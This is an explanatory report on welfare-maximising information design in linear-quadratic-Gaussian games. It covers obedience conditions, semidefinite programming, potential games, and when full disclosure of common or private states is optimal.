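# Disclosing common and private states: welfare-maximising information design with interdependent payoffs

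## What does the disclosure problem look like, and what makes a state common or private?

Information design is the branch of economic theory that studies how a designer who controls only information can influence the people who act on it, called the players. When the players' payoffs depend on one another, information changes both what each player knows about the world and what each expects the others to do. The benevolent designer considered here must decide how much to tell each player in order to make the sum of their payoffs as large as possible.

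*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019), a survey of the field, gives a small example in which two firms each decide whether to invest. Business conditions are good or bad with equal probability. Investing earns x, a number between 0 and 1, in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones, while staying out earns nothing. If x = 0.55, a firm with no information about conditions expects to lose 0.225 by investing, so it stays out. If a government announces the conditions truthfully, the firm invests only when they are good and expects to earn 0.275. With a single firm, no other announcement does better, and in general a designer who shares a lone player's aims should tell that player everything.

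This can fail with two firms. Bergemann and Morris let each firm gain an extra amount z whenever the other one invests. Suppose the government uses a vague rule that always recommends investment in good conditions and recommends it 55% of the time in bad ones. A firm that hears the recommendation expects to break even on its own investment, so it is willing to comply. The other firm then invests 77.5% of the time, instead of 50% under a truthful rule. Each firm expects 0.775z under the vague rule and 0.275 + 0.5z under the truthful one, so the vague rule is better when z exceeds 1. Neither firm considers the other's gain when deciding whether to invest, and the vague rule partly corrects for this by making both invest more often.

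That spillover affects a firm whatever the firm does. The harder case, which matters from here on, is when the other firm's investment changes the value of a firm's own investment.

### Investment by degrees

The standard model comes from Miyashita and Ui (2025), in *LQG Information Design*. (LQG stands for linear best responses, a quadratic objective and Gaussian, that is normally distributed, uncertainty.) There are n players. Player i chooses a level of investment a_i, which can be any real number, at a cost of a_i²/2, and receives

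u_i = (θ_i + β Σ g_ij a_j) a_i − a_i²/2,

where the sum runs over the other players. The bracket is the return on each unit invested. Its first part, θ_i, is player i's personal state, the uncertain quantity that enters that player's own payoff. The number g_ij is 1 if player j's investment affects player i and 0 if it does not. For two firms that affect each other, firm 1's payoff is (θ_1 + βa_2)a_1 − a_1²/2.

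If β is positive, more investment by one firm makes investment more attractive to the other, and economists call the actions strategic complements. If β is negative, it makes investment less attractive, and the actions are strategic substitutes. With two firms, β must lie between −1 and 1 for their reactions to each other to settle down.

The personal states follow a joint normal distribution. Each has variance 1, and any two have correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. Miyashita and Ui set the mean of every state to zero in this example, so negative investment means investing less than usual.

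In an earlier working paper, *LQG Information Design*, Ui (2020) shows that this quadratic form covers firms competing in quantities, firms competing in prices, games on networks and "beauty contests", in which people try to match each other's actions as well as the truth. Take two firms that choose quantities. If firm 1's price is α − bq_1 − cq_2 and its uncertain unit cost is k_1, then dividing its profit by 2b gives the payoff above, with β = −c/(2b) and θ_1 = (α − k_1)/(2b). When the two products are identical, b equals c and β is −½.

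### The order of events

1. The designer chooses an information structure, the rule that turns the true state into a signal for each player, and announces the rule to everyone.
2. Chance determines the personal states.
3. Each player receives a signal, produced according to the rule.
4. The players choose their actions simultaneously and collect their payoffs.

The designer commits to a disclosure rule before anyone knows the state and cannot change it after seeing bad news. Bergemann and Morris point out that this separates information design from models of cheap talk and signalling, where the informed party picks a message after learning the state. Commitment is a strong assumption in many settings, but they defend it as a useful benchmark. The designer need not know the state. For example, a doctor who orders a diagnostic test does not know the patient's condition, but decides how precisely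 the result will depend on it.

A strategy tells a player what to do after each possible signal. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy gives the highest expected payoff available on that player's own signal, taking the other strategies as fixed. Write σ_i for player i's equilibrium action. Raising a_i slightly changes the payoff by θ_i + β Σ g_ij a_j − a_i. The player cannot see the first two terms and has to estimate them, so the best choice sets the expected change to zero:

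σ_i = E[θ_i + β Σ g_ij σ_j | signal of player i].

Each player invests the return it expects. Since the payoff curves downward in a_i, this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Miyashita and Ui rely on an earlier theorem of Ui's to establish that every information structure produces exactly one equilibrium. With two firms, this holds because if firm 1 changes its investment by one unit, firm 2 responds by at most |β|, firm 1 responds to that by at most β², and the responses keep shrinking toward zero. The designer therefore doesn't need to consider which equilibrium the players will settle on.

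### Why welfare equals half the mean square of actions

The best response gives a short formula for what the designer is maximising. Player i's expected payoff is the expectation of (return × σ_i) − σ_i²/2. The player knows σ_i when choosing it, so the unknown return can be replaced by the player's own estimate of it, and that estimate is σ_i itself. The first term becomes E[σ_i²], and subtracting the cost leaves

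E[u_i] = ½ E[σ_i²].

Utilitarian welfare, the expected sum of payoffs, is half the sum of these mean squares. Miyashita and Ui prove the same identity for a more general class of payoffs.

The mean square of an action is its variance plus its squared average, and the designer cannot influence the average. Taking expectations on both sides of the best response removes the signals. If both firms' states have mean m, each firm's average investment must satisfy ā = m + βā, so ā = m/(1 − β) whatever signals the firms receive. Smolin and Yamashita (2026), in *Information Design in Smooth Games*, likewise find that information cannot change the average investment of a group of investors who compete for the returns on one project, though it can move investment towards the occasions when the project is good. The designer's problem is therefore to maximise the sum of the variances of the players' actions.

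In equilibrium, players vary their actions only because they have learned something that makes it worthwhile, so the variance measures how much use they make of their information. For example, a single firm with β = 0 that learns θ exactly invests θ, so its action has variance 1 and its expected payoff is ½. If a signal removes only half of its uncertainty, its action has variance ½ and its expected payoff is ¼. Variance has no value in itself. If the fully informed firm adds a random amount with variance v to its investment, its action varies more but its expected payoff falls by v/2. The identity does not apply to that firm because it is no longer playing a best response.

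Pure noise cannot affect a firm's action through the other firm's action either. Suppose two firms receive signals unrelated to θ_1 or θ_2. The best responses then require the variance of each firm's action to equal β times the covariance between the two actions. The two variances are therefore equal, and the covariance cannot exceed them in absolute value. With |β| below 1, both variances must be zero. Noise can therefore affect equilibrium actions only when the signals also carry information about the states.

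*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) separates these kinds of variation in an economy with many small investors. Errors in public information make everyone's investment move together for no good reason, while errors in private information make investments differ when they should be alike. Both reduce welfare because individual payoffs are curved. This is consistent with the identity above, which adds up all the variation that remains in equilibrium, whatever its source.

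The identity depends on the payoff having no extra term like z in the opening example. Such a term changes the sum of payoffs without changing any best response. Price competition with uncertain costs has one, because a rival's higher price brings a firm more customers, and serving them costs more when the firm's own costs are high.

### Three kinds of dependence

Players can be interdependent in three ways that are easy to confuse. The parameter β describes a player's dependence on what others do. The correlation ρ describes how closely the players' personal states move together. The interdependence weight γ describes how much another player's circumstances directly affect a player's own payoff.

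Either ρ or β can be zero when the other is not. Two wheat farmers in the same valley face the same weather, so ρ is close to 1, but neither grows enough to affect the other's price, so β is zero. Two restaurants on one street may have unrelated costs but compete for the same diners, so ρ is zero and β is negative.

For γ, think of two companies drilling on neighbouring plots. Each has a survey quantity of its own, τ_1 or τ_2, and the rock under one plot also says something about the oil under the other. With n players, let

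θ_i = τ_i + γ Σ τ_j,

where the sum again runs over the other players and the underlying states τ are independent with equal variance. The form comes from Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, who use it in a model of providing a public good. For two players, θ_1 and θ_2 share a covariance of 2γ and each has variance 1 + γ² (in units of the variance of τ), so their correlation is

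ρ = 2γ/(1 + γ²).

Dividing both states by √(1 + γ²) brings their variance back to 1 without affecting the correlation.

| Weight on the other's underlying state (γ) | Correlation of personal states (ρ) | Share of the variance of θ_1 that τ_1 alone explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

As players give more weight to each other's circumstances, the correlation between their personal states rises quickly at first and then flattens. With two players, giving the other's circumstances half the weight of one's own already produces a correlation of 0.8. The correlation rises faster with more players. For n players and a weight of γ, it is ρ = (2γ + (n − 2)γ²)/(1 + (n − 1)γ²), so with ten players a weight of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.92.

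The two ends of the table are the common-value and private-value cases. In the common-value case, all personal states are the same random variable, so ρ = 1, which here means γ = 1. For example, the investors in Angeletos and Pavan all put money into one new sector whose productivity nobody knows. In the private-value case, personal states differ at least in part, so ρ is below 1. In Smolin and Yamashita's example, two firms set prices, and each faces its own independent demand shock.

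In their 2009 paper, Bergemann and Morris use "private values" only for γ = 0 and call every other case interdependent. This report follows Miyashita and Ui, who count states as private whenever their correlation is below 1, even at 0.99. The case γ = 0, where the states are unrelated, is therefore called "independent private values" here.

Two firms' returns can also be correlated when γ is zero, if the underlying states are correlated, as when one season's weather affects two separate harvests. A correlation of 0.8 could arise this way or because γ is 0.5. If the players know nothing at the outset, the designer faces the same problem either way, because payoffs depend only on θ_1 and θ_2. If each player already knows their own τ, the problems differ, because the farmer then knows everything about their own return, while the driller with γ = 0.5 still faces a fifth of the original variance.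 Smolin and Yamashita allow for both sources by using separate parameters for the weights on own and others' states, the correlation between states, and the interaction between actions.

### Kinds of disclosure

Under full disclosure, every player learns the whole state, here both θ_1 and θ_2. Under no disclosure, the signal is the same in every state, so players keep their initial beliefs. Partial disclosure is anything in between, such as telling both firms the sum θ_1 + θ_2 but not the two values separately.

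Signals can be public or personalised. A public signal is one message for all players, like a published forecast. Personalised signals differ from player to player, as when each firm learns its own state and nothing about its rival's, and they can leave a player unsure what the other has heard. In the invest-or-stay-out example, Bergemann and Morris describe a rule that recommends investment to both firms in good conditions and to only one, chosen by coin toss, in bad conditions. A firm that hears "invest" puts the chance of good conditions at two thirds and is willing to follow the recommendation, as the obedience condition requires, but it cannot tell whether the other firm is investing too.

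The best response and the welfare identity are enough to compare some simple rules. The table compares them for two firms with independent states, each with mean zero and variance 1.

| Rule | Firm 1's investment | Welfare if β = ½ | Welfare if β = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each firm learns its own state | θ_1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both firms learn the sum | (θ_1 + θ_2)/(2(1 − β)) | 2 | 0.22 |
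| Full disclosure | (θ_1 + βθ_2)/(1 − β²) | 2.22 | 2.22 |

The two middle rows compare telling each firm its own state with telling both firms the sum. Learning its own state removes all of firm 1's uncertainty about θ_1, while learning the sum removes only half. With complements, the sum is still worth twice as much as the personalised signals, because both firms know that the other has heard the same news and they can expand together. With substitutes, moving together hurts, and the sum is worth less than a quarter as much as the personalised signals. How much each player learns about their own state is therefore not enough to rank two rules. In the common-value case, the two rules are equivalent, because a firm's own state, the sum and the whole state all give the same information.

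Even under full disclosure, the firms do not invest as a single owner would want. For each extra unit firm 1 invests, firm 2's payoff changes by βa_2, but firm 1 ignores this effect. When choosing each firm's investment, a single owner would give the other firm's investment a weight of 2β, while the separate firms give it a weight of β. The designer cannot dictate the firms' investments and can only choose what they know when they decide.

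The table shows four of infinitely many possible rules. A designer could also add noise, tell one firm everything and the other nothing, or send each firm its own weighted mixture of the two states. The question is which rule makes the players' actions vary most in equilibrium, whether it is ever best by that measure to tell everyone everything, and how the answer changes as γ goes from 0 to 1.

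## How is the best information structure found?

The designer cannot compare every possible disclosure rule, but many rules lead to the same behaviour, and welfare depends only on behaviour. Economists therefore first look for the best behaviour that signals can produce, then work out which signals produce it.

### From signals to recommendations

Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, imagine a mediator who knows the state and privately recommends an action to each player. They call a joint distribution of states and recommended actions a Bayes correlated equilibrium if the states keep their original probabilities and every player is willing to follow a recommendation while knowing nothing else. This willingness is the obedience condition. For player i it requires

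E[u_i(a_i, a_−i, θ) | a_i] ≥ E[u_i(a_i′, a_−i, θ) | a_i]

for every recommendation a_i and every alternative a_i′, where a_−i stands for everyone else's actions.

These distributions are exactly the outcomes that players can reach in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium under some information structure. Ui's 2020 working paper has a short proof. It takes any information structure and replaces each player's signal with the action that signal would have led to. Several signals may lead to the same action, so the player may now know less. But if an action is best after each of those signals, it is also best for a player who knows only that one of them occurred. Conversely, in any Bayes correlated equilibrium, the designer can use the recommendations as signals, and following them is an equilibrium.

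For example, take two firms with β = ½ that both learn both states. Firm 1 invests (θ_1 + ½θ_2)/¾, which is 4/3 both when θ_1 = 1 and θ_2 = 0 and when θ_1 = 0 and θ_2 = 2. If the designer sends firm 1 only the number 4/3, the firm cannot tell these cases apart, but it is still willing to invest 4/3. Firm 2 invests 2/3 in the first case and 8/3 in the second, so firm 1's return, θ_1 + ½a_2, is 4/3 in both.

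The informativeness measure s_i covers only what a player's recommended action reveals about that player's state, so it can be below 100% even when the player knows everything. With independent states and full disclosure, observing firm 1's action removes a share 1/(1 + β²) of the variance of θ_1, or 80% in this example.

Bergemann and Morris let the mediator know the state even though no player does. They concede that this seems contrived as part of a definition of equilibrium, but the assumption makes the equivalence exact. In information design, the mediator is the designer. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, extend the result to players who already have information of their own and may receive more. The players in this section start with no information of their own.

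### Obedience as an equation

With quadratic payoffs, obedience reduces to one equation per player. A player who knows only the recommendation σ_i will follow it if it equals the expected return:

σ_i = E[θ_i + β Σ g_ij σ_j | σ_i].

Subtract the average from each side, multiply both sides by σ_i − E[σ_i], and take expectations. The result is

Var(σ_i) = Cov(σ_i, θ_i) + β Σ g_ij Cov(σ_i, σ_j).

The right-hand side is the covariance between the player's action and the return on it. Dividing by Var(σ_i) shows that when the recommendation rises by one unit, the return must also rise by one unit on average. If the return rose by only 0.8, a firm advised to invest 10 more than usual would want to invest only 8 more.

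Full disclosure must satisfy this equation because it produces an equilibrium, and the two-firm case is a useful check. Firm 1 invests σ_1 = (θ_1 + βθ_2)/(1 − β²), and firm 2 does the same with the states swapped. If the states have variance 1 and correlation ρ, then

- Var(σ_1) = (1 + β² + 2βρ)/(1 − β²)²
- Cov(σ_1, θ_1) = (1 + βρ)/(1 − β²)
- Cov(σ_1, σ_2) = (2β + ρ(1 + β²))/(1 − β²)².

If we put Cov(σ_1, θ_1) over the common denominator (1 − β²)² and add β times Cov(σ_1, σ_2), the numerator is (1 + βρ)(1 − β²) + 2β² + βρ(1 + β²), which simplifies to 1 + β² + 2βρ, as required.

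The same check works for any proposed rule. The table shows the check for firm 1 when the states are independent and β = ¼. The last row is the single owner's plan described earlier, which puts a weight of 2β on the other firm's investment.

| Recommendation to firm 1 | Var(σ_1) | Cov(σ_1, θ_1) | β Cov(σ_1, σ_2) | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own state, θ_1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Multiple of the sum, (θ_1 + θ_2)/1.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 | Yes |
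| Full-disclosure action | 1.21 | 1.07 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Single owner's plan, (θ_1 + ½θ_2)/¾ | 2.22 | 1.33 | 0.44 | No |

Under the owner's plan, the last two covariances add up to 1.78, which is 80% of the variance, 2.22. Firm 1 would therefore invest only 80% of what the designer recommended. The owner's plan would produce a higher total payoff, but the firms would not follow it.

### Which covariances are possible

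Obedience alone does not ensure that a set of variances and covariances is possible. For a single firm, or one with β = 0, it requires only that Var(σ) and Cov(σ, θ) equal the same number v. This would allow v = 4, four times the variance that a fully informed firm achieves. But the correlation between σ and θ is v/√v = √v, which would then be 2. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so v can be at most 1.

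With more players, the same kind of limit applies to the whole table of variances and covariances. Let X contain the variances and covariances of the actions, Y the covariances between actions and states, and Z the fixed variances and covariances of the states. Together they form the joint covariance matrix

M = [X Y; Yᵀ Z],

where the semicolon starts a new row of blocks and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. This matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that every weighted sum of the actions and states has a variance of at least zero. For example, three firms' actions cannot all have a correlation of −0.8 with one another. If each action had variance 1, their sum would have variance 3 − 4.8 = −1.8. Bergemann and Morris show that n players' actions can have a common correlation no lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −½ for three players.

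### Why these conditions are enough

Every information structure leads to a covariance matrix that is positive semidefinite and satisfies obedience. Miyashita and Ui show that, conversely, the designer can find signals that produce any such matrix.

1. Because the matrix is positive semidefinite, there are normally distributed recommendations σ that have exactly these variances and covariances with one another and with the normally distributed states. The designer gives them the averages that equilibrium requires and sends σ_i to player i.
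2. When two variables are jointly normal, the best estimate of one given the other is a straight line, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the known variable.
3. Obedience makes this slope 1 for each player's return, given that player's recommendation. The averages also match, so the expected return equals σ_i.
4. Following the recommendation is therefore a best response when the others do the same. Each information structure has only one equilibrium, so this is what the players will do.

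The proof also shows that the designer can use only normal signals without reducing welfare. The derivation of obedience did not assume normal signals, so the covariance matrix of any information structure meets both conditions. Some normal information structure therefore has the same matrix and gives the same welfare. Suppose the designer tells a single firm only whether θ is above or below zero. The firm invests 0.80 or −0.80, so its action has variance 0.64. A signal equal to θ plus independent normal noise with variance 0.57 gives the same action variance and the same expected payoff.

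Ui's 2020 working paper allowed only normal signals. The August 2025 version by Miyashita and Ui allowed any signals and proved that some normal information structure is always optimal. The proof needs the states to be normal, because otherwise the designer might be unable to construct the recommendations in step 1.

### The semidefinite programme

The designer's problem is now to choose the blocks X and Y. Let G be the matrix of links g_ij, I the identity matrix, and Q = I − βG. The problem is to

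maximise Var(σ_1) + … + Var(σ_n)

subject to diag(XQᵀ) = diag(Y) and M being positive semidefinite.

Here diag picks out the diagonal entries, so the equation is the obedience condition for all players at once. The objective is twice the part of welfare that information can affect.

This is a semidefinite programme, a generalisation of linear programming. The objective and the equations are still linear, but an unknown matrix must be positive semidefinite, where a linear programme requires unknown numbers to be nonnegative. For two firms with separate states, the matrix M has seven unknown entries and obedience imposes two equations. For ten firms, there are 155 unknown entries and ten equations. Standard software can solve problems of this size, and Miyashita and Ui used a Python package for their simulations.

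If two covariance matrices satisfy the constraints, so does their average. A search therefore cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but worse than some distant one. The same property means that when players have interchangeable positions, as two identical firms do, at least one optimal rule treats them alike. If a rule that told only one firm the state were optimal, the rule with the firms' roles swapped would be too, and so would a symmetric rule that produces the average of the two covariance matrices.

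### Proving that nothing does better

Computer searches give numerical results for particular cases. One way to prove that a rule is optimal is to find an upper bound on what any rule can achieve and show that the rule reaches it.

Start with a single firm whose state has mean zero and variance 1. Obedience means that Cov(σ, θ) − Var(σ) is zero, so adding λ times this difference to the objective does not change it:

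Var(σ) = E[λσθ − (λ − 1)σ²].

If λ is above 1, the expression in brackets is largest for each value of θ at σ = λθ/(2(λ − 1)), where it equals λ²θ²/(4(λ − 1)). No information structure can therefore give the firm's action a variance above λ²/(4(λ − 1)). This ceiling is 1.125 when λ = 3 and 1 when λ = 2. Full disclosure gives a variance of 1, so it is optimal.

The Lagrange multiplier λ measures how much the designer would gain if the obedience condition were slightly looser. At λ = 2, letting the variance of the action exceed its covariance with the return by 0.01 would raise the largest possible variance by about 0.02.

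With n players, each obedience equation gets its own multiplier λ_i. Put them on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, and define

A = ½(ΛQ + QᵀΛ) − I and B = ½Λ.

Measuring σ and θ from their means, the total variance of the actions equals E[2σᵀBθ − σᵀAσ]. Suppose that some matrix Γ makes θᵀΓθ at least as large as the expression in brackets for all possible actions and states. Then the expected value of θᵀΓθ, which is tr(ΓZ), the sum of the diagonal entries of ΓZ, is a ceiling on total variance. Finding the lowest such ceiling is the dual problem:

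minimise tr(ΓZ) over Λ and Γ

subject to [A −B; −Bᵀ Γ] being positive semidefinite.

Miyashita and Ui prove that the lowest upper bound given by the dual problem equals the highest total variance that signals can achieve, a property called strong duality. Their proof assumes that Q + Qᵀ is positive definite, which also guarantees a unique equilibrium.

A rule reaches the ceiling only if its actions maximise the expression in brackets in every state, apart from cases with zero probability. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives Miyashita and Ui's optimality condition:

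A(σ − mean of σ) = B(θ − mean of θ).

A normal information structure is optimal if and only if its equilibrium actions satisfy this equation for some multipliers that meet the dual constraint. For two identical firms, one multiplier λ is enough, and the equation for firm 1 is

(λ − 1)σ_1 − λβσ_2 = ½λθ_1,

with actions and states measured from their means. To show that a proposed rule is optimal, one needs to find a value of λ that satisfies both firms' equations and the dual constraint. If there is no such value, some other rule gives higher welfare.

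Designers with other quadratic aims can use the same method, with different matrices A and B.

### What the players know together

If B has full rank, different states always give different values of Bθ. The optimality condition then implies that the players' actions determine the state, so the rule is state-identifiable. If A is invertible, the condition implies that the state determines the actions, so the rule is noise-free.

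For utilitarian welfare, the best rule is always state-identifiable. The dual constraint requires A to be positive semidefinite, so its diagonal entries, λ_i − 1, cannot be negative. Every multiplier λ_i is therefore at least 1, and B, whose diagonal entries are λ_i/2, is invertible.

A direct argument also shows that the actions under an optimal rule together leave no doubt about θ_1. Suppose they did leave some doubt, and let r be the part of θ_1 that the actions do not predict, so that r is uncorrelated with all of them. The designer can recommend σ_1 + r to player 1 instead of σ_1. The variance of player 1's action and its covariance with θ_1 both rise by Var(r), while its covariances with the other actions stay the same. Everyone still obeys, and welfare rises by half of Var(r), so the original rule was not optimal.

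This improves on one of the rules compared earlier, which tells two firms with independent states only the sum θ_1 + θ_2. When β = ½, both firms invest exactly that sum, and welfare is 2. Their actions don't reveal how the sum divides between the two states, so r = (θ_1 − θ_2)/2, which has variance ½. Recommending 1.5θ_1 + 0.5θ_2 to firm 1 while still telling firm 2 the sum raises welfare to 2.25, already more than the 2.22 from full disclosure.

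State-identifiability describes what an outsider could learn by seeing everyone's actions. The players choose simultaneously, so they cannot learn from one another's actions before choosing. A player may know only part of the state, even of their own state, as long as someone else's action reveals the missing part. For example, when each of two firms learns only its own state, their investments together reveal both states, but neither firm knows anything about the other's state if the two are independent. This rule is both state-identifiable and noise-free, but a rule with both properties can still be far from optimal. With β = ½, the welfare from this one is only 1.

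On a network, row i of the optimality condition involves only θ_i, player i's action and the actions of players directly linked to player i. If ten firms form a ring and each interacts only with the firms on either side, an outsider can therefore work out a firm's state from its own investment and those of its two neighbours. Miyashita and Ui also computed optimal rules for four players who were all linked to each other, linked in a ring, or linked only through one central player. In every case they plotted, the four actions together revealed every player's state, although individual players often had only partial information.

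The guarantee applies to payoffs without an extra spillover term. In an example from Ui's 2020 working paper, players contribute to a public good and are uncertain about their own costs. The good has diminishing returns, and its value does not depend on those costs. Ui shows that no disclosure gives the highest total payoff. Information saves costs by letting players contribute more when their costs are low, but it also makes contributions vary, which lowers the average value of the good. Obedience makes the savings equal to 2/n of this loss, where n is the number of players, so the savings fully offset the loss with two players but not with more.

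Whether the best rule is also noise-free depends on the states. When personal states differ even slightly, they can vary separately, so Bθ can take any value. The actions can match every value only if A is invertible. The best rule in the private-value case is therefore noise-free as well as state-identifiable, and Miyashita and Ui prove that it is unique.

When the players share one state θ, Bθ can vary in only one direction, and A need not be invertible. Take two firms whose investments are strategic substitutes, and suppose that λ − 1 = λ|β|. The optimality condition is then the same equation for both firms:

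(λ − 1)(σ_1 + σ_2) = ½λθ.

This fixes the firms' total investment in each state but not how it is split between them. The designer can send firm 1 a signal based on θ + e and firm 2 one based on θ − e, where e is random noise unrelated to the state θ. Neither firm knows the state, but the noise cancels out when their investments are added together. Miyashita and Ui find that a rule of this kind is optimal when the investments are strong enough substitutes.

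## When does more information always help?

### From one decision-maker to a team

Free information cannot make a lone decision-maker worse off. Someone who receives a more detailed signal can still follow the plan they made for a less detailed one, and will depart from it only to do better. Here, one signal is more detailed than another if the person can work out the second from the first.

In a game, a player's information also affects what the others do, so more information can do harm. Ui and Yoshizawa (2013), in *Characterizing Social Value of Information*, trace this problem to Hirshleifer, who found in 1971 that public news can harm people by removing their chance to insure. Suppose two farmers want to agree to share their harvests in case one crop fails. If an accurate forecast reveals, before they sign, whose crop will fail, the other farmer will refuse. Ahead of time, both would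 have preferred to have no forecast.

*Continuity Properties of Value Functions in Information Structures* (2021) notes that more information can help or hurt the player who receives it in a general game, but cannot hurt that player in a zero-sum game or a team. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always have the same total, so a benevolent designer cannot raise total welfare. A team is a more useful benchmark. Its members control different actions and have different information, but they share one payoff function.

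The standard theory of teams comes from *Team Decision Problems* (Radner, 1962). If every member of a team receives a more detailed signal, they can all still carry out their old plans, so the team's best achievable expected payoff cannot fall.

However, team members who each respond best to the others' choices may still fail to find the best joint plan. Suppose two people share the payoff 2a_1a_2 − ½(a_1² + a_2²). If both choose 0, neither can gain by changing only their own action, but they would earn 1 if both chose 1. Radner proved that, under some technical conditions, plans that are best responses to one another give the team its highest expected payoff when the shared payoff is concave, meaning that it curves downward even when several actions change together.

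### A game that behaves like a team

The two firms in the investment model are not a team, because each cares only about its own payoff. But consider the function

P = θ_1a_1 + θ_2a_2 + βa_1a_2 − ½(a_1² + a_2²).

If firm 1 alone changes its investment, P changes by exactly as much as firm 1's payoff, because the terms in P that are missing from firm 1's payoff, θ_2a_2 − a_2²/2, do not involve a_1. The same holds for firm 2. A function with this property is a potential, and each firm responds to its information as if it were maximising the expected value of P.

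Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, uses this to apply Radner's theorems to games whose players have different goals. The argument is short for two firms. Let σ_1 and σ_2 be the equilibrium actions, and change them by any amounts d_1 and d_2 that depend only on each firm's own signal. The expected potential changes by

E[(θ_1 + βσ_2 − σ_1)d_1] + E[(θ_2 + βσ_1 − σ_2)d_2] − ½E[d_1² + d_2² − 2βd_1d_2].

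The first two terms are zero because each firm's best response sets the expected value of the bracket to zero after every signal. The last term cannot raise the total when |β| is below 1. The firms therefore reach the highest expected potential that their information allows, although neither firm aims to maximise it.

More detailed information can therefore never lower the expected potential, and full disclosure maximises it. The argument does not depend on the correlation between θ_1 and θ_2, so the result holds for both common and private states.

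The argument requires the interaction to be symmetric. Ui shows that a game with quadratic payoffs has a potential exactly when player j's action affects the return on player i's action as much as i's affects the return on j's. This condition usually holds when firms with linear demand compete in quantities or prices. If firm 2's investment affects firm 1's return but not the other way round, the game has no potential, so the comparison with a team does not apply.

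Even a team can't rank every pair of information structures by how much each member knows. Ui revisits Crémer's 1990 comparison of "shared knowledge", where both members see the state with the same error, and "diversified knowledge", where they see it with independent errors of the same size. Neither is more detailed than the other. Shared knowledge is better for a team with strategic complements, and diversified knowledge for one with substitutes. For example, suppose the shared state and the errors each have variance 1. When β = ½, the team's expected payoff is 1 under shared knowledge and 0.67 under diversified knowledge. When β = −½, the values are 0.33 and 0.40.

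### The effect that no player counts

The sum of the two firms' payoffs contains the product βa_1a_2 twice, once for each firm. The potential contains it only once. Therefore

welfare = P + βa_1a_2.

The second term measures the effect on the other firm that each firm ignores when it invests. With more players, the extra term is the sum of βa_ia_j over all linked pairs.

The obedience condition implies that, in equilibrium, the expected potential is ½(E[θ_1σ_1] + E[θ_2σ_2]), so it measures how closely the firms' actions follow their own states. The next table breaks down welfare under the rules compared earlier, for two firms with independent states of mean zero and variance 1. The mixed rule recommends 1.5θ_1 + 0.5θ_2 to firm 1 and reveals the sum to firm 2.

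| β | Rule | Expected potential | Expected βa_1a_2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Each firm learns its own state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | Both firms learn the sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ½ | Mixed rule | 1.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| ½ | Full disclosure | 1.33 | 0.89 | 2.22 |
| −½ | Each firm learns its own state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −½ | Both firms learn the sum | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0.22 |
| −½ | Full disclosure | 1.33 | 0.89 | 2.22 |

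Full disclosure gives the highest potential for both values of β, as it must. But when β = ½, moving from the mixed rule to full disclosure raises the potential by 0.08 and lowers the other term by 0.11. Total welfare therefore falls, even though both firms know more and each benefits when the other invests more.

When links are symmetric, no rule achieves a higher potential than full disclosure, so any rule with higher welfare must achieve a higher value of βa_1a_2. This term is larger when the firms' investments move together if they are complements, and when they move in opposite directions if they are substitutes. Full disclosure is best if it also maximises this term. It can still be best if it doesn't, as long as no other rule raises the term by more than it lowers the potential.

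Other games can have further effects that no player counts. Ui studies two players with a shared state θ and payoffs that, in the notation used here, are

u_1 = 2θa_1 + 2βa_1a_2 − a_1² − κa_2² + 2μθa_2,

with the roles swapped for player 2. The numbers κ and μ have no influence on anyone's behaviour, because player 1 cannot change the terms that contain them. Total expected payoff is

(1 − κ)(E[σ_1²] + E[σ_2²]) + 2μ(E[θσ_1] + E[θσ_2]).

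Setting κ = μ = 1 makes the game a team game. If κ = 1 and μ = 0, information does not affect the total.

Ui compares full disclosure with noisy signals whose errors may have a common part and a private part. Full disclosure is at least as good as any of these signals if κ ≤ 1 and μ ≥ 0, and no better than any of them if κ ≥ 1 and μ ≤ 0. Two games can therefore produce identical behaviour after every signal but require opposite disclosure policies. The errors in this comparison are never negatively correlated, so a designer who can choose any signal may do better than full disclosure even when κ and μ are both zero.

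### A disagreement about full disclosure

Sezer, Khazaei and Eksin (2023), in *Maximizing Social Welfare and Agreement via Information Design in Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games*, report much more favourable results for full disclosure than Miyashita and Ui do. They conclude that full disclosure maximises social welfare whenever players share one state and the payoff coefficients are symmetric. They extend this to private states when every pair of players interacts equally strongly and the covariances between states are not too large.

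By contrast, Miyashita and Ui find that when everyone is linked to everyone else and the state is shared, full disclosure is optimal only if β is at least −1/(n + 1). When states are private, they find it optimal only if β = 0.

Two simple examples support Miyashita and Ui. Two firms with independent states and β = ½ meet Sezer and colleagues' conditions for private states, but the mixed rule in the table gives higher welfare than full disclosure. With a shared state and β = −½, welfare is 0.5 when only one firm learns the state and 0.44 when both do.

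The source of the disagreement appears to be a factor of 2. For two players, Sezer and colleagues use the payoff

u_1 = −a_1² − 2ha_1a_2 + 2θ_1a_1 + d_1,

where h equals −β and d_1 can depend on the state and the other player's action, but not on a_1. Apart from d_1, this is twice the payoff used in the investment model. Adding the two payoffs gives

−a_1² − a_2² − 4ha_1a_2 + 2θ_1a_1 + 2θ_2a_2 + d_1 + d_2.

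But the matrix that they use for social welfare corresponds to

−a_1² − a_2² − 2ha_1a_2 + 2θ_1a_1 + 2θ_2a_2.

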